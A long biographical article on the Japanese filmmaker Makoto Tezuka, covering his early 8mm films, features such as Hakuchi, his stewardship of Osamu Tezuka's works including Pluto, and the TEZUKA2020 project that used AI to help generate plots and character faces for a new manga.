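# Makoto Tezuka: Filmmaker, Visualist and Steward of Osamu Tezuka's Works

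## How did Makoto Tezuka become a filmmaker, and what does he mean by "visualist"?

Makoto Tezuka (手塚眞, born in Tokyo on 11 August 1961) is a Japanese director of films and anime. He spells his name Macoto Tezka in Roman letters, as do most festival programmes. He made amateur films as a teenager, directed his first commercial feature, *The Legend of the Stardust Brothers*, at 23, and took the war fantasy *Hakuchi* to the Venice festival in 1999. He is the eldest son of the manga artist Osamu Tezuka and a director of the company that manages his father's works. He later led two projects that made new manga with the help of AI.

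Osamu Tezuka, who died in 1989, is the central figure of postwar Japanese comics. *手塚治虫の実験アニメーションの表現技法* (Oh, 2009), a study of his experimental animation, credits him with laying the foundations of "story manga", comics with a sustained plot, and notes that he is known in Japan as the "god of manga". In 1963 his studio, Mushi Production, launched *Astro Boy* as a weekly half-hour television series, a pace the industry had thought impossible. In 1968 he founded a second company, Tezuka Productions, which licenses his works, supervises what others make from them and runs its own animation studio.

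### Next door to the studio

Tezuka grew up next door to his father's animation studio and learned a good deal from its staff, but he also discovered there that he wanted to do something else. He described this in a masterclass at the Bucheon fantastic film festival in South Korea, which Screen Daily reported. He said he could have gone into commercial animation, but he had loved monster movies more since primary school. At home he had preferred the monster series *Ultra Q* to *W3*, which his father's studio was producing. Then he saw Christopher Lee's *Dracula* on television, and after that every horror film he could find, back to *Nosferatu* and *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*. Monsters, horror and art belonged together for him because they all gave him a feeling that everyday life did not.

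In a book of his own, he also explains that because his father's works were always close at hand, he went looking for something else and never immersed himself in them.

People who sell or review his films tend to tell this story more dramatically. A press release from the British distributor Third Window Films, published in SciFi Japan's *THE LEGEND OF THE STARDUST BROTHERS*, mentions the pressure of the Tezuka name, and Bitel (2020), in *VOD film review*, describes the young director as trying to escape his father's shadow. But according to Psychocinematography's *Special Report*, a blogger's account of meeting him in 2018, Tezuka says he has never had a complex about his father. He treats being Osamu Tezuka's son as part of his work and keeps it apart from himself as a director. That account may be a little too simple, since he also admitted in Bucheon that he sometimes deliberately makes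 something "very un-Tezuka-like". He also never kept entirely away from his father's work. Anime News Network's *Makoto TEZUKA*, a credits page that readers help to compile, lists him as director of live-action material in episode 52 of the 1980 *Astro Boy* series, a job he would have done at about 20.

Makoto Tezuka told The Lady Miz Diva (2019), in *Japan Cuts 2019 Interview*, that his father loved his first film. He added that Osamu Tezuka might have chosen film over manga had he been born later, so that "if anything, I was following in his dreams". Osamu Tezuka's own words give this some support. Oh quotes him telling the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in 1979 that animation was his real dream and the reason he had become a manga artist.

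### The 8mm films

Tezuka taught himself to make films, starting at 16 or 17, when conditions in Japan were good for amateurs. According to the Harvard Film Archive, the big Japanese studios of the 1970s had largely retreated into sexploitation and blockbusters, while amateurs across the country were shooting *jishu* ("self-made") films and showing them on their own circuits, often to sizeable audiences. The industry noticed, and in 1978 a major studio let Sogo Ishii, aged 21, co-direct a commercial remake of his 16-minute 8mm film, *Panic in High School*.

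Tezuka made *Fantastic Party* at high school, and it won a special award for high-school students at a festival of 8mm films. Nagisa Oshima, the director of *In the Realm of the Senses*, was on the jury and praised it. *UNK* followed in 1979, when Tezuka was 18, and won the short-film prize at the Pia Film Festival, the main showcase for self-made cinema. Terhechte's (2016) note for the Berlin film festival describes *UNK* as a 15-minute remake of Spielberg's *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, with charming special effects and a last sequence that Tezuka made by scratching and painting the film strip by hand. A Paris festival that showed it in 2018 described it as a tribute to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The abstract ending may explain the disagreement, since *2001* also finishes in a rush of coloured light.

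In *High-School-Terror*, a six-minute film also from 1979, ghosts haunt two schoolgirls in an empty school building. Terhechte (2016), in *High-School-Terror*, says that nobody screened it for two years and that it confirmed Tezuka as a precise director of horror. The Paris programme, L'Étrange Festival's *High-school terror* (2018), finds in it all the codes of "J-horror", the wave of Japanese ghost films that reached the world around 2000. That comparison is made in hindsight. The film has these elements early, but that doesn't show whether later directors drew on it.

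Tezuka next directed *Moment* (1981), after entering the film department of Nihon University. At 75 minutes it was as long as a feature, though not in a feature format. It won a following among young people in Japan, and the Forum section of the Berlin festival showed it in 1984, a year before his first commercial work.

The Pia prizes brought his films to the audience for amateur cinema. Oshima praised them to distribution companies, so people in the film business knew Tezuka's name before he had anything to sell them. Tezuka himself emphasizes his early start. When his friends reached 20, they wondered whether creative work should stay a hobby, but he had already decided by that age.

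### *The Legend of the Stardust Brothers*

In 1980 Haruo Chikada, a musician, critic and television personality, released a soundtrack album for a film that did not exist. He later met Tezuka on a television programme, and they found that they both loved *Phantom of the Paradise*, Brian De Palma's rock musical. Chikada wanted someone to turn his album into a real film. Talking to Asian Movie Pulse, Tezuka compared the project to *Tommy*, which The Who recorded as an album years before Ken Russell filmed it.

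The songs came first. Tezuka wrote a screenplay to fit them, and Chikada composed more music for the scenes that had none. In the story, a shady manager forces two rival singers, a punk and a new-wave stylist, to become a synth-pop duo. They become famous almost at once, but their success ends when a politician's son wants to be a star and a briefcase of cash changes hands. Tezuka added zombies, dance routines, sketches in the style of Monty Python and an animated hallucination. The film couldn't afford Tezuka Productions, so the manga artist Yosuke Takahashi drew the hallucination for free.

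No film company backed the production. Tezuka shot on 16mm with a cast of mostly his and Chikada's musician friends, though Fletcher and Third's *Macoto Tezuka* quotes his estimate that more than 100 people took part. He prepared as if for an anime, storyboarding every shot himself, but found that the actors and crew could not reproduce his drawings. He was not embarrassed to approach famous people. He told the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ) in December 2018 that for one surprise appearance he first asked Toshiro Mifune, who wanted a million yen for each second of footage. He then tried Akira Kurosawa, who was busy with *Ran*, then Oshima, and then the artist Taro Okamoto, who refused to play a politician. In the end he used an actor in Hitler make-up.

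The film opened in Japan in June 1985, and critics were harsh about its budget and acting. The first Tokyo International Film Festival turned it down. Accounts of the public's response differ. Tezuka says audiences seemed pleased, while Fletcher and Third call it a box-office failure and Screen Slate's *The Legend of the Stardust Brothers* (2019) says audiences neglected it too. Probably few people came, but those who did enjoyed it. Tezuka blames weak promotion, a little-known cast and a national cinema that was then very serious. He had expected his debut to bring work, as *Pee-wee's Big Adventure* did for Tim Burton, but he got no offers. His next big feature did not come until 1999, but he directed the 75-minute *Youkai tengoku: Ghost Hero* in 1990, so Screen Slate's claim that the flop stopped his feature career for more than a decade is slightly too strong.

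The film came back in two stages. For its 30th anniversary, some of the old cast and crew held a concert and persuaded a reluctant Tezuka to make a sequel, *The Brand New Legend of the Stardust Brothers* (2016). One of the musicians promised sponsors, but they withdrew after production began. Tezuka carried on because he had always felt he could have done better the first time. The Tokyo festival accepted this one. He told Asian Movie Pulse that the young viewers he had aimed it at could not follow it, while fans of the original loved it. He told The Lady Miz Diva that it had too many new ideas for those fans, which is hard to reconcile with the other account.

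The revival abroad began in October 2018, when Third Window Films premiered a restored director's cut of the 1985 film at the Sitges festival in Spain. The film then screened in Hawaii, California and New York, came out on disc, and reached the streaming service MUBI in March 2021. Burgos (2021), in *Crazy, Crazy, Game!*, called it "a giddy live-action cartoon" and enjoyed the irony that a film about two vanished pop idols had nearly vanished itself. Bitel praised its refusal to settle into a genre but found more misses than hits. Leslie Felperin's Guardian review, of which IMDb carries an extract, ran under a headline with praise for the soundtrack and doubt about the need for a revival.

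### "Visualist"

Tezuka began calling himself a visualist as a student, and the word is still on his business card. He has explained it in two ways. He does too many kinds of work to list a title for each, so he chose one that covers them all. "I am visualising visions," he told The Lady Miz Diva. He also reasoned that a visualist did not have to work the way film directors do. Older directors used to advise him to finish the script before shooting and to choose actors carefully, and he found some of this advice stifling, especially after seeing their films.

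The label also brought him work, which he may not have foreseen. He told his audience in Bucheon that because nobody else in Japan uses it, people with a new medium tend to offer him the job. He says it also got him onto Kurosawa's set in 1991, when he made a documentary about the filming of *Rhapsody in August*. By his account, the set was closed to other film directors, but he was let in as a visualist. His well-known surname probably helped too.

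His work outside cinema supports the claim about new media fairly well. In 1991 he directed *Todai-ji Densetsu Kongo Kitan*, a programme on the legend of the great temple at Nara, when high-definition television production was just emerging. *Macoto Tezka*, the profile on the website of his company, Neontetra, lists digital software and events alongside his films. The software includes *Fin Fin on Teo the Magic Planet*, a 1990s program he directed about an imaginary animal. He was also going to direct a Nintendo 64 game based on his father's *Jungle Emperor*, but development problems ended the project.

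All of that is image-making in an ordinary sense. The word "visualist" fits less easily with the opening ceremony of the 2001 East Asian Games, for which he was general director, since a ceremony consists mostly of people moving around a stadium. It fits even less easily with the robot he was trying to build in 2019. When asked about it, he answered that the robot, too, comes through his vision. On that reading, the word means that a work starts with something he has pictured, which hardly limits what the work can be. A stage designer or an architect could claim the title on the same terms. The definition is loose, but it has helped him stay available for many kinds of work. He has not used it to play down cinema, and has said, "First and foremost, I want to make films."

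### *Hakuchi*

Tezuka spent longest on *Hakuchi* (1999), known in English as *The Innocent*, which took ten years to develop. It adapts a 1946 story by Ango Sakaguchi, a novelist of the immediate postwar years, about a man who shelters his neighbour's mentally disabled wife during the air raids on Tokyo. Tezuka wrote the screenplay and changed the period in which the war takes place. FilmAffinity's *Hakuchi* places the action in an alternative 1990s in which the Second World War never ended and bombers come every night. Festival des 3 Continents' *The Innocent*, a programme entry from the festival in Nantes, describes the setting only as "an unknown time".

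Izawa (Tadanobu Asano) is an assistant at a television station who wants to make films. He lives in a slum among a prostitute, a pickpocket, a beggar and a madman, all driven out of their minds by the war, and he thinks about suicide every day. At work, Ginga, the star of the country's most popular show, takes an interest in him and makes his life miserable. At home, he finds Sayo, his neighbour's wife, hiding in his room. She hardly speaks. They comfort each other and fall in love, and they find some meaning in being alive just as the bombs set everything around them on fire.

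By putting Izawa in television, Tezuka could film both the old wooden slum and the gaudy station that keeps the public entertained while the city burns. He had a huge set built in Niigata prefecture, on the Sea of Japan coast, and the film runs for 146 minutes. Like *Stardust Brothers*, it satirizes show business, but the tone is otherwise very different. It was the most ambitious film he had made without his father's characters, yet his father's company, Tezuka Productions, produced it. That connection still confuses people. FilmAffinity lists *Hakuchi* under "Osamu Tezuka Adaptations" on the same page that credits Sakaguchi as the source.

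Onderhond's *Hakuchi*, a blog review written about twenty years after the film's release, gives the fullest description of its style. The reviewer saw a film that combines grim, poetic drama with retro science-fiction fantasy, and a traditional Japanese setting with splashes of pop colour, restless camera work and showy editing. He gave it four and a half stars out of five, but found the score too modest for the images, the computer-generated shots too ambitious for the budget, and the available copies murky. He thought it was obvious why the film had remained a niche taste, since it makes no concessions to either art-house or genre audiences. Cinephilia101's *Hakuchi* (2012) also liked the film, but for nearly opposite reasons, praising its classical structure and believable psychology. That review found in Tezuka his father's eye for composition, though knowing the surname may have suggested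 the resemblance. Both reviewers are enthusiasts writing years later, so their reviews are better evidence about the film than about its reception in 1999.

Short biographies often credit *Hakuchi* with a "digital award" from the Venice festival. This was the Future Film Festival Digital Award, one of the independent prizes given at Venice each year by outside bodies rather than the main jury. The Future Film Festival is a separate event in Bologna, devoted to animation and special effects, and 1999 was its first year. *Hakuchi* played at Venice that year outside the main competition, in a section called Dreams and Visions that also included *Fight Club* and *Being John Malkovich*. *Being John Malkovich* received the digital award's special mention, while the Golden Lion, the festival's highest prize, went to Zhang Yimou's *Not One Less*. *Oshii's Sky Crawlers Wins Venice Fest's Digital Award*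 (Loo, 2008) reports that by 2008 the Bologna festival sponsored a sidebar at Venice to honour films made with digital technology. Ten films were in contention, and the winner was known before Venice announced its top awards. The digital award is *Hakuchi*'s best-known honour, although the film's warmest reviewer found its digital technique the weakest part.

Venice gave Tezuka an international name, and *Hakuchi* later screened in South Korea, Latin America, France and Bahrain. But in the following years he wrote and directed only one more original film, the 133-minute thriller *Black Kiss* (2004), whose Japanese title means "Synchronicity". By then he had also taken on the television anime of his father's *Black Jack*, which occupied him for five years.

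## What does he do with his father's works?

Tezuka directed *Black Jack* for Tezuka Productions, the company his father founded, and he also sits on its board. English-language articles sometimes wrongly call him the company's "head" or "president". Its *Company Profile* lists Takayuki Matsutani as president and Tezuka as one of four directors, alongside Rumiko Tezuka, Masayuki Kibuchi and Norio Nakamura. "Director" here means a board member, not a film director.

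Matsutani has run the company for most of its existence. He was a magazine editor who handled Osamu Tezuka's manga before he joined the company in 1973 as the artist's manager, and he became president in April 1985, according to a notice of his appointment as chairman of VIPO, a body that promotes the Japanese film and television industry (VIPO, 2010). So when Osamu Tezuka died in 1989, a professional manager had already been in charge for almost four years, and Makoto did not have to take over. The company's list of officers may be somewhat out of date, because the history printed with it stops in 2018, and Matsutani now appears to be chairman. Makoto also owns part of the company, according to Psychocinematography. He set up his own separate firm, Neontetra, in 1993 as a personal business office.

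His other posts are harder to date. Neontetra's *TZK zone*, a profile whose latest entries are from 2014, lists him as representative of the board of the Osamu Tezuka Foundation and honorary curator and production supervisor of the Osamu Tezuka Manga Museum. It also credits him with planning and producing the museum, which opened in 1994, though the city of Takarazuka runs it. He planned the Osamu Tezuka exhibition at the Edo-Tokyo Museum and the company's official website, and has sat on the committee for a national examination in intellectual property management.

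He therefore adapts his father's works as a filmmaker and, as an owner, decides what others may do with them. He probably sees only some of what the company licenses. The company has one division for publishing and adaptations, another for advertising, merchandise and exhibitions, an animation studio near Tokyo and a subsidiary in Beijing. The studio also animates manga by other people, such as the romantic comedy *The Quintessential Quintuplets*.

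### Directing *Black Jack* and *Barbara*

*Black Jack* is one of Osamu Tezuka's best-known manga and draws on his medical training (he earned a doctorate in medicine in 1961). The hero is a brilliant, unlicensed surgeon who charges enormous fees, and most chapters cover a complete case. Makoto Tezuka was working on a live-action film of the manga when he received an offer to direct an animated series instead.

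The weekly series ran from 11 October 2004 to 6 March 2006, and a sequel, *Black Jack 21*, followed from April to September 2006. Some sources date the start of the series to 2003 because of *The 4 Miracles of Life*, a television special directed by Tezuka that aired on 22 December that year. The company's own history gives 2005. This looks like a slip, because a separate list of works by Tezuka Productions gives 2004, and the page that gives 2005 also has two different years for Osamu Tezuka's death.

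Tezuka also directed *The Two Doctors of Darkness*, a cinema film that came out in December 2005, while the series was still on air, and supervised the short film released with it. He wrote few of the television scripts himself. Anime News Network credits him with four of the first series' more than sixty episodes and with the storyboards for two of its opening sequences. His main job was to coordinate the work of many writers and animators over two years of almost weekly television. The series won a Tokyo Anime Award.

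The company had already adapted *Black Jack* for an older audience, in a series of videos from 1993 and a cinema film in 1996. Tezuka's version aired early on Monday evenings, when families were watching, which limited how much surgery he could show. People who know the manga for its cruelty may well find his series mild, but the manga ran in a weekly magazine for boys, so a version for children hardly betrays it.

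*Tezuka's Barbara* (2019) is closer to the films he makes that aren't based on his father's work. It adapts his father's 1970s manga for adults. A successful novelist finds a drunken young woman in Shinjuku station in Tokyo and takes her home. He writes better with her there, but he also becomes obsessed, and the story moves into the occult. Goro Inagaki plays the novelist and Fumi Nikaido plays Barbara. Tezuka directed and edited the film. Christopher Doyle, best known for the films he shot for Wong Kar-wai in Hong Kong, was the cinematographer. The film premiered at the Tokyo International Film Festival, which had turned down Tezuka's first feature 34 years earlier.

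Makoto Tezuka told Psychocinematography's blogger in 2018 that he had no specific reason for choosing to film *Barbara* from among his father's hundreds of titles, although his love of horror makes the choice look deliberate. He said he had always had plans to film his father's works, and *Barbara* was the only one that had survived. That is a believable account of how films get financed, but it doesn't explain why he kept this plan alive for years. In the same conversation he said, "I came to understand my father", without explaining what he meant. He was talking about his film projects and had already read the manga, so the understanding probably came from adapting his father's works.

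### Finishing *Legend of the Forest*

*Legend of the Forest* was a different problem because his father had left it incomplete. Osamu Tezuka planned it as an animated film without dialogue, set to the four movements of Tchaikovsky's Fourth Symphony. He released the first and last movements in 1987 as Part 1, and died just over a year later without making the middle two.

The parts Osamu had finished tell a story about loggers destroying a forest and also trace the history of animation. The opening movement starts with still drawings and moves through older cartoon styles to the full, fluid motion associated with Disney. In the last movement, the forest creatures move fluidly, while the humans who attack them move in the cheap, jerky style of television animation. Osamu was partly making fun of himself, since his studio had made that style standard in Japan with *Astro Boy*.

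Makoto Tezuka announced in 2008 that he would complete the film. The second movement premiered in 2014 at the animation festival in Hiroshima, and the Japan Society in New York showed it with Part 1 the following February. Whatever his father had intended for this movement, every image in it had to be new. He could work from the music, which set the length and mood, and from the two outer movements, which set the theme. Part 1 deliberately keeps changing its style, so he had no single style to copy, and imitating Osamu Tezuka's drawing would have missed the point of the film.

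The result is a new short film by Makoto Tezuka that fits into a structure his father created. The term used in his own profile, "a continuation", seems more accurate than "completion", because Part 2 supplies only the second movement and the symphony still lacks its third.

### Supervising *Pluto*

Tezuka has probably had more influence on his father's reputation through *Pluto*, a manga he neither wrote nor drew. The series, by Naoki Urasawa and his producer and co-author Takashi Nagasaki, retells "The Greatest Robot on Earth", an *Astro Boy* story from 1964–65 in which a giant robot called Pluto sets out to destroy the strongest robots in the world. The credits in Viz Media's English edition read "supervised by Macoto Tezka" and, separately, "with the cooperation of Tezuka Productions", so the supervision was his own job, distinct from the company's permission.

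Urasawa was born in 1960, a year before Tezuka, and "The Greatest Robot on Earth" was his introduction to manga. In Dexerto's *Pluto creator opens up on “monumental” Astro Boy reboot*, he recalls that Tezuka Productions wanted the manga industry to join in celebrating the birth of Astro Boy, which the original manga sets in April 2003. Urasawa asked whether any artist had the guts to remake the story. Every editor told him to do it himself, but he refused because he didn't think he could handle the pressure. Later, he and an editor he had long known began to wonder what would happen if Gesicht, a robot detective with a small part in the original, had his own story. He couldn't let the idea go, and sent drawings to the company. A year later, Tezuka telephoned and invited him to dinner, where he surprised Urasawa by offering to hand him the story.

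EBSCO's reference article on the manga describes a harder negotiation. Urasawa and Nagasaki approached the company in 2002, and Tezuka turned them down. They persisted, and he agreed after they made their case to him in person on 28 March 2003. The two versions are compatible if the year of silence in Urasawa's story was a refusal, and the dinner may have been the presentation. Anime Senpai's *Pluto Was Supposed to Be Written by a Completely Different Author* puts the approval in September 2003, but that is when the manga began to appear, so the March date is more likely to be right. On 28 March, Astro Boy's birthday was ten days away, far too soon for a manga to mark it. The plan had been for a single instalment, but Urasawa and Nagasaki eventually published 65.

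Tezuka approved major changes. Urasawa turned an adventure for boys into a murder mystery for adults and made Gesicht the main character. Astro Boy, the most famous robot in Japan, is a supporting character who looks like an ordinary child. Urasawa drew everything in his own realistic style, without the round shapes that make Osamu Tezuka's pages instantly recognisable. He kept the story of robots being hunted down one by one and the original's sadness about machines built to fight.

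If that counts as faithful, a new work can change the drawing style, the genre, the intended age of the reader and even the hero. Judging by this case, Tezuka asks that it keep the central concern of the original and that the artist have a style of his own. His initial refusal suggests that he does not give permission easily, even to a famous author. *Legend of the Forest* fits the same standard, since there too an imitation would have been less faithful than new work. However, this is an inference from what he has approved, and it rests mostly on one case.

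Matsutani takes a similar position for the company. In his greeting on its website, he recalls that in the 1970s Osamu Tezuka refused to let a publisher reprint his manga as paperbacks, because he had drawn them for the larger pages of weekly magazines. Tezuka gave in only after years of requests, and only for adult titles with simple lines. Most of his works are now on sale as paperbacks and e-books. Matsutani defends this by citing better printing, and says the company's goal is to pass on a message, "the importance of life". Almost any change of format would preserve that message, and it is so broad that very few proposals would conflict with it.

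The company is much stricter with the original pages. In 2007 it began to digitise and colour all of Osamu Tezuka's published manga, more than 150,000 pages, and his former assistants reproduced the colour charts they had used when he was alive. It is reasonable to judge restoring an old work differently from making a new one based on it. Osamu Tezuka also wanted to remake his own work. He disliked the first *Astro Boy* television series, and from 1974 he wanted a new one, which he got in 1980.

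Tezuka part-owns the company that benefits when a new version sells, and he never immersed himself in his father's manga, so a sceptic could still object to the arrangement. Former assistants, or readers like Urasawa, may know the works better. The best answer to these objections is the reception of *Pluto*. It won a prize at the Japan Media Arts Festival and, in 2005, the top award at the Tezuka Osamu Cultural Prize, which is named after his father but run by a newspaper, the *Asahi Shimbun*. Tezuka's distance from the originals may even have helped, since a more devoted guardian might not have let Urasawa change so much.

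His other large job as a supervisor is *Atom: The Beginning*, a manga drawn by Tetsuro Kasahara. It is set before Astro Boy exists, when the two scientists who will matter most in his life are still students building a robot together. Anime News Network credits Tezuka with supervising the manga, and with supervising and helping to plan the 2017 television anime. A prequel gives its makers more freedom than a remake because there are no original scenes to compare with the new ones, but it has to lead to a future that readers already know. The story also raised the question of how such a robot might really work, and Tezuka's conversations with AI researchers began around this project.

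### The Scholastic agreement

The company's largest recent agreement for new manga is with the American children's publisher Scholastic, and nothing published about it credits Makoto Tezuka. In August 2026 Scholastic announced that its comics imprint, Graphix, would rework five of Osamu Tezuka's series for children. The Beat's *Scholastic will reimagine five more Tezuka classics* lists them as *Atom Cat*, *Princess Knight*, *The Three-Eyed One*, *Triton of the Sea* and *Zero Man*. The American author Samuel Sattin will write them. Scholastic says Japanese artists will draw them but has not named any. Lotusland Comics' *Scholastic and Tezuka Productions Teaming Up to Reimagine Five of Osamu Tezuka’s* (2026), a blog post that relays the announcement, adds that the rights are exclusive. Hirotaka Ishiwata, a publishing manager in Tezuka Productions' adaptations division, said the company had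 "immense trust" in Sattin.

That trust comes from *Unico: Awakening*, a new version of a 1976 manga about a small unicorn. Sattin told Publishers Weekly (*The Latest Unicorn*, 2024) that he began working with Tezuka Productions in 2019 and then brought in the Japanese artist duo Gurihiru. They raised money on Kickstarter in 2022 and, according to Scholastic, reached their target within 24 hours. Scholastic then took on the series. Three volumes have come out since August 2024, with sales in more than 17 countries. The plan in 2024 was for four to eight volumes. It is now eight, and the last will finish a story that Osamu Tezuka left incomplete.

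Sattin, an American writer, is doing for *Unico* roughly what Makoto Tezuka did for *Legend of the Forest*, but most of Sattin's readers will never have seen the original. The Beat reports that only one of the five titles in the new agreement, *Princess Knight*, is available in English in its original form. Japanese readers could compare *Pluto* with the original story and decide whether Urasawa had been faithful. The company's judgement matters more for *Triton of the Sea* and *The Three-Eyed One*, because American children will mostly meet them through Sattin.

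*The Ribbon Hero*, an animated film based on *Princess Knight*, reached Netflix on 8 August 2026, less than two weeks before news of the Scholastic agreement. Netflix Tudum's *New Anime The Ribbon Hero Is a Bold New Take* (2026) names Yuki Igarashi as the film's director and describes it as his first feature. A different team is adapting the manga as a children's comic under the Scholastic agreement, and Tezuka Productions links the two projects.

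## How did he come to lead AI-assisted manga projects?

While supervising *Atom: The Beginning*, Tezuka had many chances, from about 2014, to talk to AI researchers. One of them asked whether he thought they could "get away with" using AI to make a new Osamu Tezuka manga. Tezuka recalls this in *Can AI draw manga?* (2020), an interview on the website of Kioxia, the Japanese memory-chip maker that later backed the attempt. He had a lot of thoughts about recreating a dead artist's style with technology, but if people would enjoy the result, he wanted to try. He lacked a team of AI experts and a company to support them.

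Kioxia approached Makoto Tezuka with a proposal in 2019. The company was about to drop the name Toshiba Memory and wanted publicity for its new one. Ryohei Orihara, the engineer who led the project, says in Kioxia's *Co-creating with AI* (2022) that it began as a way to promote the AI technology the company uses. He and his colleagues liked the idea of a manga project because 9 February, the anniversary of Osamu Tezuka's death, is Manga Day in Japan. They had little time before February, because the project started around July 2019, according to The Japan Times, or that autumn, according to Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio University professor in charge of the AI.

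Tezuka doubted that AI-assisted manga would work. Google Arts & Culture's *The Philosophy Behind the Latest Osamu Tezuka x AI Project* (2020) quotes him as saying that manga is a pure expression of human imagination, so AI alone would struggle to recreate it, especially in a hurry. He joined because he was curious and because the engineers greatly respected his father. His family connection probably mattered more than his work as a visualist, since Kioxia wanted Osamu Tezuka's manga and Makoto sat on the board of the company that controlled it.

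The original slogan, as Kurihara gave it in a Keio magazine in 2020, was that the team would bring Osamu Tezuka back to life with AI and have this AI Tezuka make a new manga. About a month before the official start, the team concluded that AI could not make a manga by itself, so AI would supply plots and faces and people would do the rest. More than 50 people worked on the project, named TEZUKA2020, for about half a year, and Makoto Tezuka led the creative team.

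### From 129 plots to one

Staff at Tezuka Productions broke each of 130 self-contained stories by Osamu Tezuka into 13 phases, according to Kioxia's *What is science, the future, and freedom?* (2020). A program then generated outlines of new stories from this analysis rather than from the manga pages, so anything it captured about Osamu Tezuka's storytelling depended on the staff's judgement.

The program produced 129 plots, each about a page long. Orihara says they were just lists of keywords, and only about a fifth made sense as stories. Ten went to Tezuka, who impressed the engineers by sorting them into plots for a single episode and plots for a series. But he was not interested in most of the plots the engineers were confident about. According to Orihara, the engineers had been looking for perfection, while Tezuka wanted something he had not already seen or thought about.

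The plot he preferred included the words "actors" and "Greece" and a phrase about a world between reality and fiction. Kioxia's *Can AI Be "Creative"?* (2020) sets out the AI's plot in three acts. In the first, the hero makes offerings to the gods in Hibiya, a district of central Tokyo, loses his memory and resolves to tackle a problem. In the second, he rescues a hostage, enjoys a short peace, finds himself alone and in desperate trouble, and escapes. In the third, he confronts "the life-sustaining gas", wins, and feels relieved. Apart from Hibiya, the hostage and the gas, the plot could fit almost any adventure film.

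People turned the AI's output into the story of *Paidon* (*Phaedo* on Kioxia's English pages), in which a homeless philosopher and his robot bird, Apollo, solve crimes in Tokyo in 2030. The Greek names probably come from the keyword. The writers kept the AI's idea that the hero is an actor, although the main story does not need it. They also gave him a detailed past, including a father and a childhood, none of which appears in the manga. Tezuka thought this would make the hero's words and actions more convincing. Orihara later described the AI's output as a random series of dots, which Tezuka "skillfully connected into an engaging story". By that description, Tezuka and his colleagues did most of the storytelling.

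Tezuka gives the AI more credit. He gained confidence in the project when he saw that a hero in the AI's output could be a man, a woman or an animal, depending on the scene. In most stories this would be a mistake, but he thought it could happen in one of his father's, since the main character of *Princess Knight* is both male and female. However, a program that had learned nothing from Osamu Tezuka could also lose track of its hero. The team could have checked whether the changes came from his work by giving the program another artist's stories and comparing the results, but Kioxia's accounts don't mention such a test.

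### The face problem

The faces were much harder. The team used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples, in this case faces from Osamu Tezuka's manga. Training adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, so it gets better at imitating the examples.

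A GAN normally needs tens of thousands of examples. Kazushi Mukaiyama, a professor at Future University Hakodate, collected faces with his students. This was slow because software for detecting human faces often failed on drawn ones. Kioxia's *We took on an unprecedented project to create manga characters of Tezuka* (2020) says the team started with about 4,500 images and added altered copies, such as mirror images, to reach about 18,000. The results still looked more like patterns than people. In Kioxia's *What potential did world's first manga created in collaboration by humans* (2020), Orihara recalls Tezuka's reaction: "I wanted a face, at the very least."

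The faces were hard for the GAN to learn, partly because manga characters seldom look straight at the reader and partly because Osamu Tezuka exaggerated. His son gives the example of Professor Ochanomizu, a scientist in *Astro Boy*, whose nose is bigger than any real person's. Readers easily see him as human, but his face has little in common with Astro Boy's, and the GAN had to find a pattern that covered both. The team got better results using only female characters, whose faces are more regular, but the results still weren't good enough.

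Atsushi Kunimatsu, a Kioxia engineer who usually works on storage drives, then suggested transfer learning, which means taking a model that already performs one task and training it further on a related one. The model would first learn the structure of a face, such as two eyes above a nose, from hundreds of thousands of photographs of people. It would then train on the manga, and would no longer have to learn that structure from a few thousand drawings.

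Kurihara objected. He wanted the project to advance research, and he asked whether using methods that did not fit its true purpose would make it meaningless. Tezuka replied that Osamu Tezuka had practised by copying real faces, and this helped to win Kurihara over. The reply showed that the method partly resembled his father's way of working, but it did not address whether the method would contribute to research. It was still a good argument for a team trying to make the manga that Osamu Tezuka might have drawn.

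The team tried using the faces of anime characters, but one of the manga artists pointed out that the model would learn the animators' style instead. They settled on StyleGAN, a model that the chip company NVIDIA had already trained on photographs of people, and continued its training with the manga.

Now they got faces, and many looked like Osamu Tezuka's work. One closely resembled Shumari, the hero of one of his manga, although the team had not used any pictures of Shumari. Makoto Tezuka took this as a sign that the AI had learned from the other characters. The resemblance is reasonable evidence that the model was doing more than copying, but people who search many faces for a resemblance will probably find one. Shigeto Ikehara, who became Osamu Tezuka's assistant at 18, was more reserved. In Kioxia's *Sometimes delicate, sometimes bold* (2020), he judges about 20% of the AI's character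 designs to be "Tezuka-like".

Nobody had a clear definition of "Tezuka-like". Masato Ishiwata, the creative director of Tezuka Productions, said he found it difficult to define because Osamu Tezuka's drawings vary so much that they do not look like one artist's work. Orihara admits that at first he had no idea how to explain what the AI had learned. He hoped that if Tezuka Productions endorsed the result, nobody would ask. Kioxia's pages described Makoto Tezuka as the only person on the project who truly knew what the term meant. His approval therefore became the practical test of success.

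The story also needed a hero with expressive eyes. Atsushi Nakajima, another Kioxia engineer, mixed the features of the generated faces, for example by putting one character's eyes on another or blending two faces in different proportions. The team chose a face with a bit of darkness in it. Artists then designed the clothes and drew the manga. Kioxia had also built a robot arm to imitate Osamu Tezuka's pen strokes, but it could only draw accurate outlines with a felt-tip pen. It could not reproduce how he varied his pen's angle and pressure.

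Accounts differ on the amount of training material. Kioxia (2020), announcing the English edition, gives 130 stories and 6,000 images. Other figures range from 65 works in The Japan Times to 160 works and 20,000 images in Google Arts & Culture, perhaps partly because some counts include altered copies.

### The editor who said no

Toshihiro Miura, the editor-in-chief of Kodansha's weekly magazine *Morning*, at first declined to publish *Paidon* "because too much human intervention was involved". His objection was fair, since it would have been misleading to sell the work as a manga by AI.

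Miura changed his mind after meeting Kurihara, who told him that the more he studied AI, the more he realised how incredible humans are. This reminded Miura of the scientist who builds Astro Boy, and he began to see the project as a study of how people make manga. He agreed to publish it on the understanding that the discussion would cover the production process as well as the comic. Kioxia posted a series of interviews about the process online the day before publication. The interviews are advertising, but they describe the failed faces and nonsensical plots quite openly, and a company promoting its AI had little reason to exaggerate how much of the work people did.

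The first part appeared on 27 February 2020 and the second in April, with the project named as the author. Miura thought some of the characters felt very Tezuka-like but found the story "still far from perfect". Nao Tokui, who researches AI and music, also noticed gaps in the plot, but he liked them because they hinted that a machine was involved. In 2021, Kioxia announced that the project had won a silver prize from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The award was not entirely independent, since Orihara had been the society's vice president until 2019.

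### *Black Jack* with GPT-4

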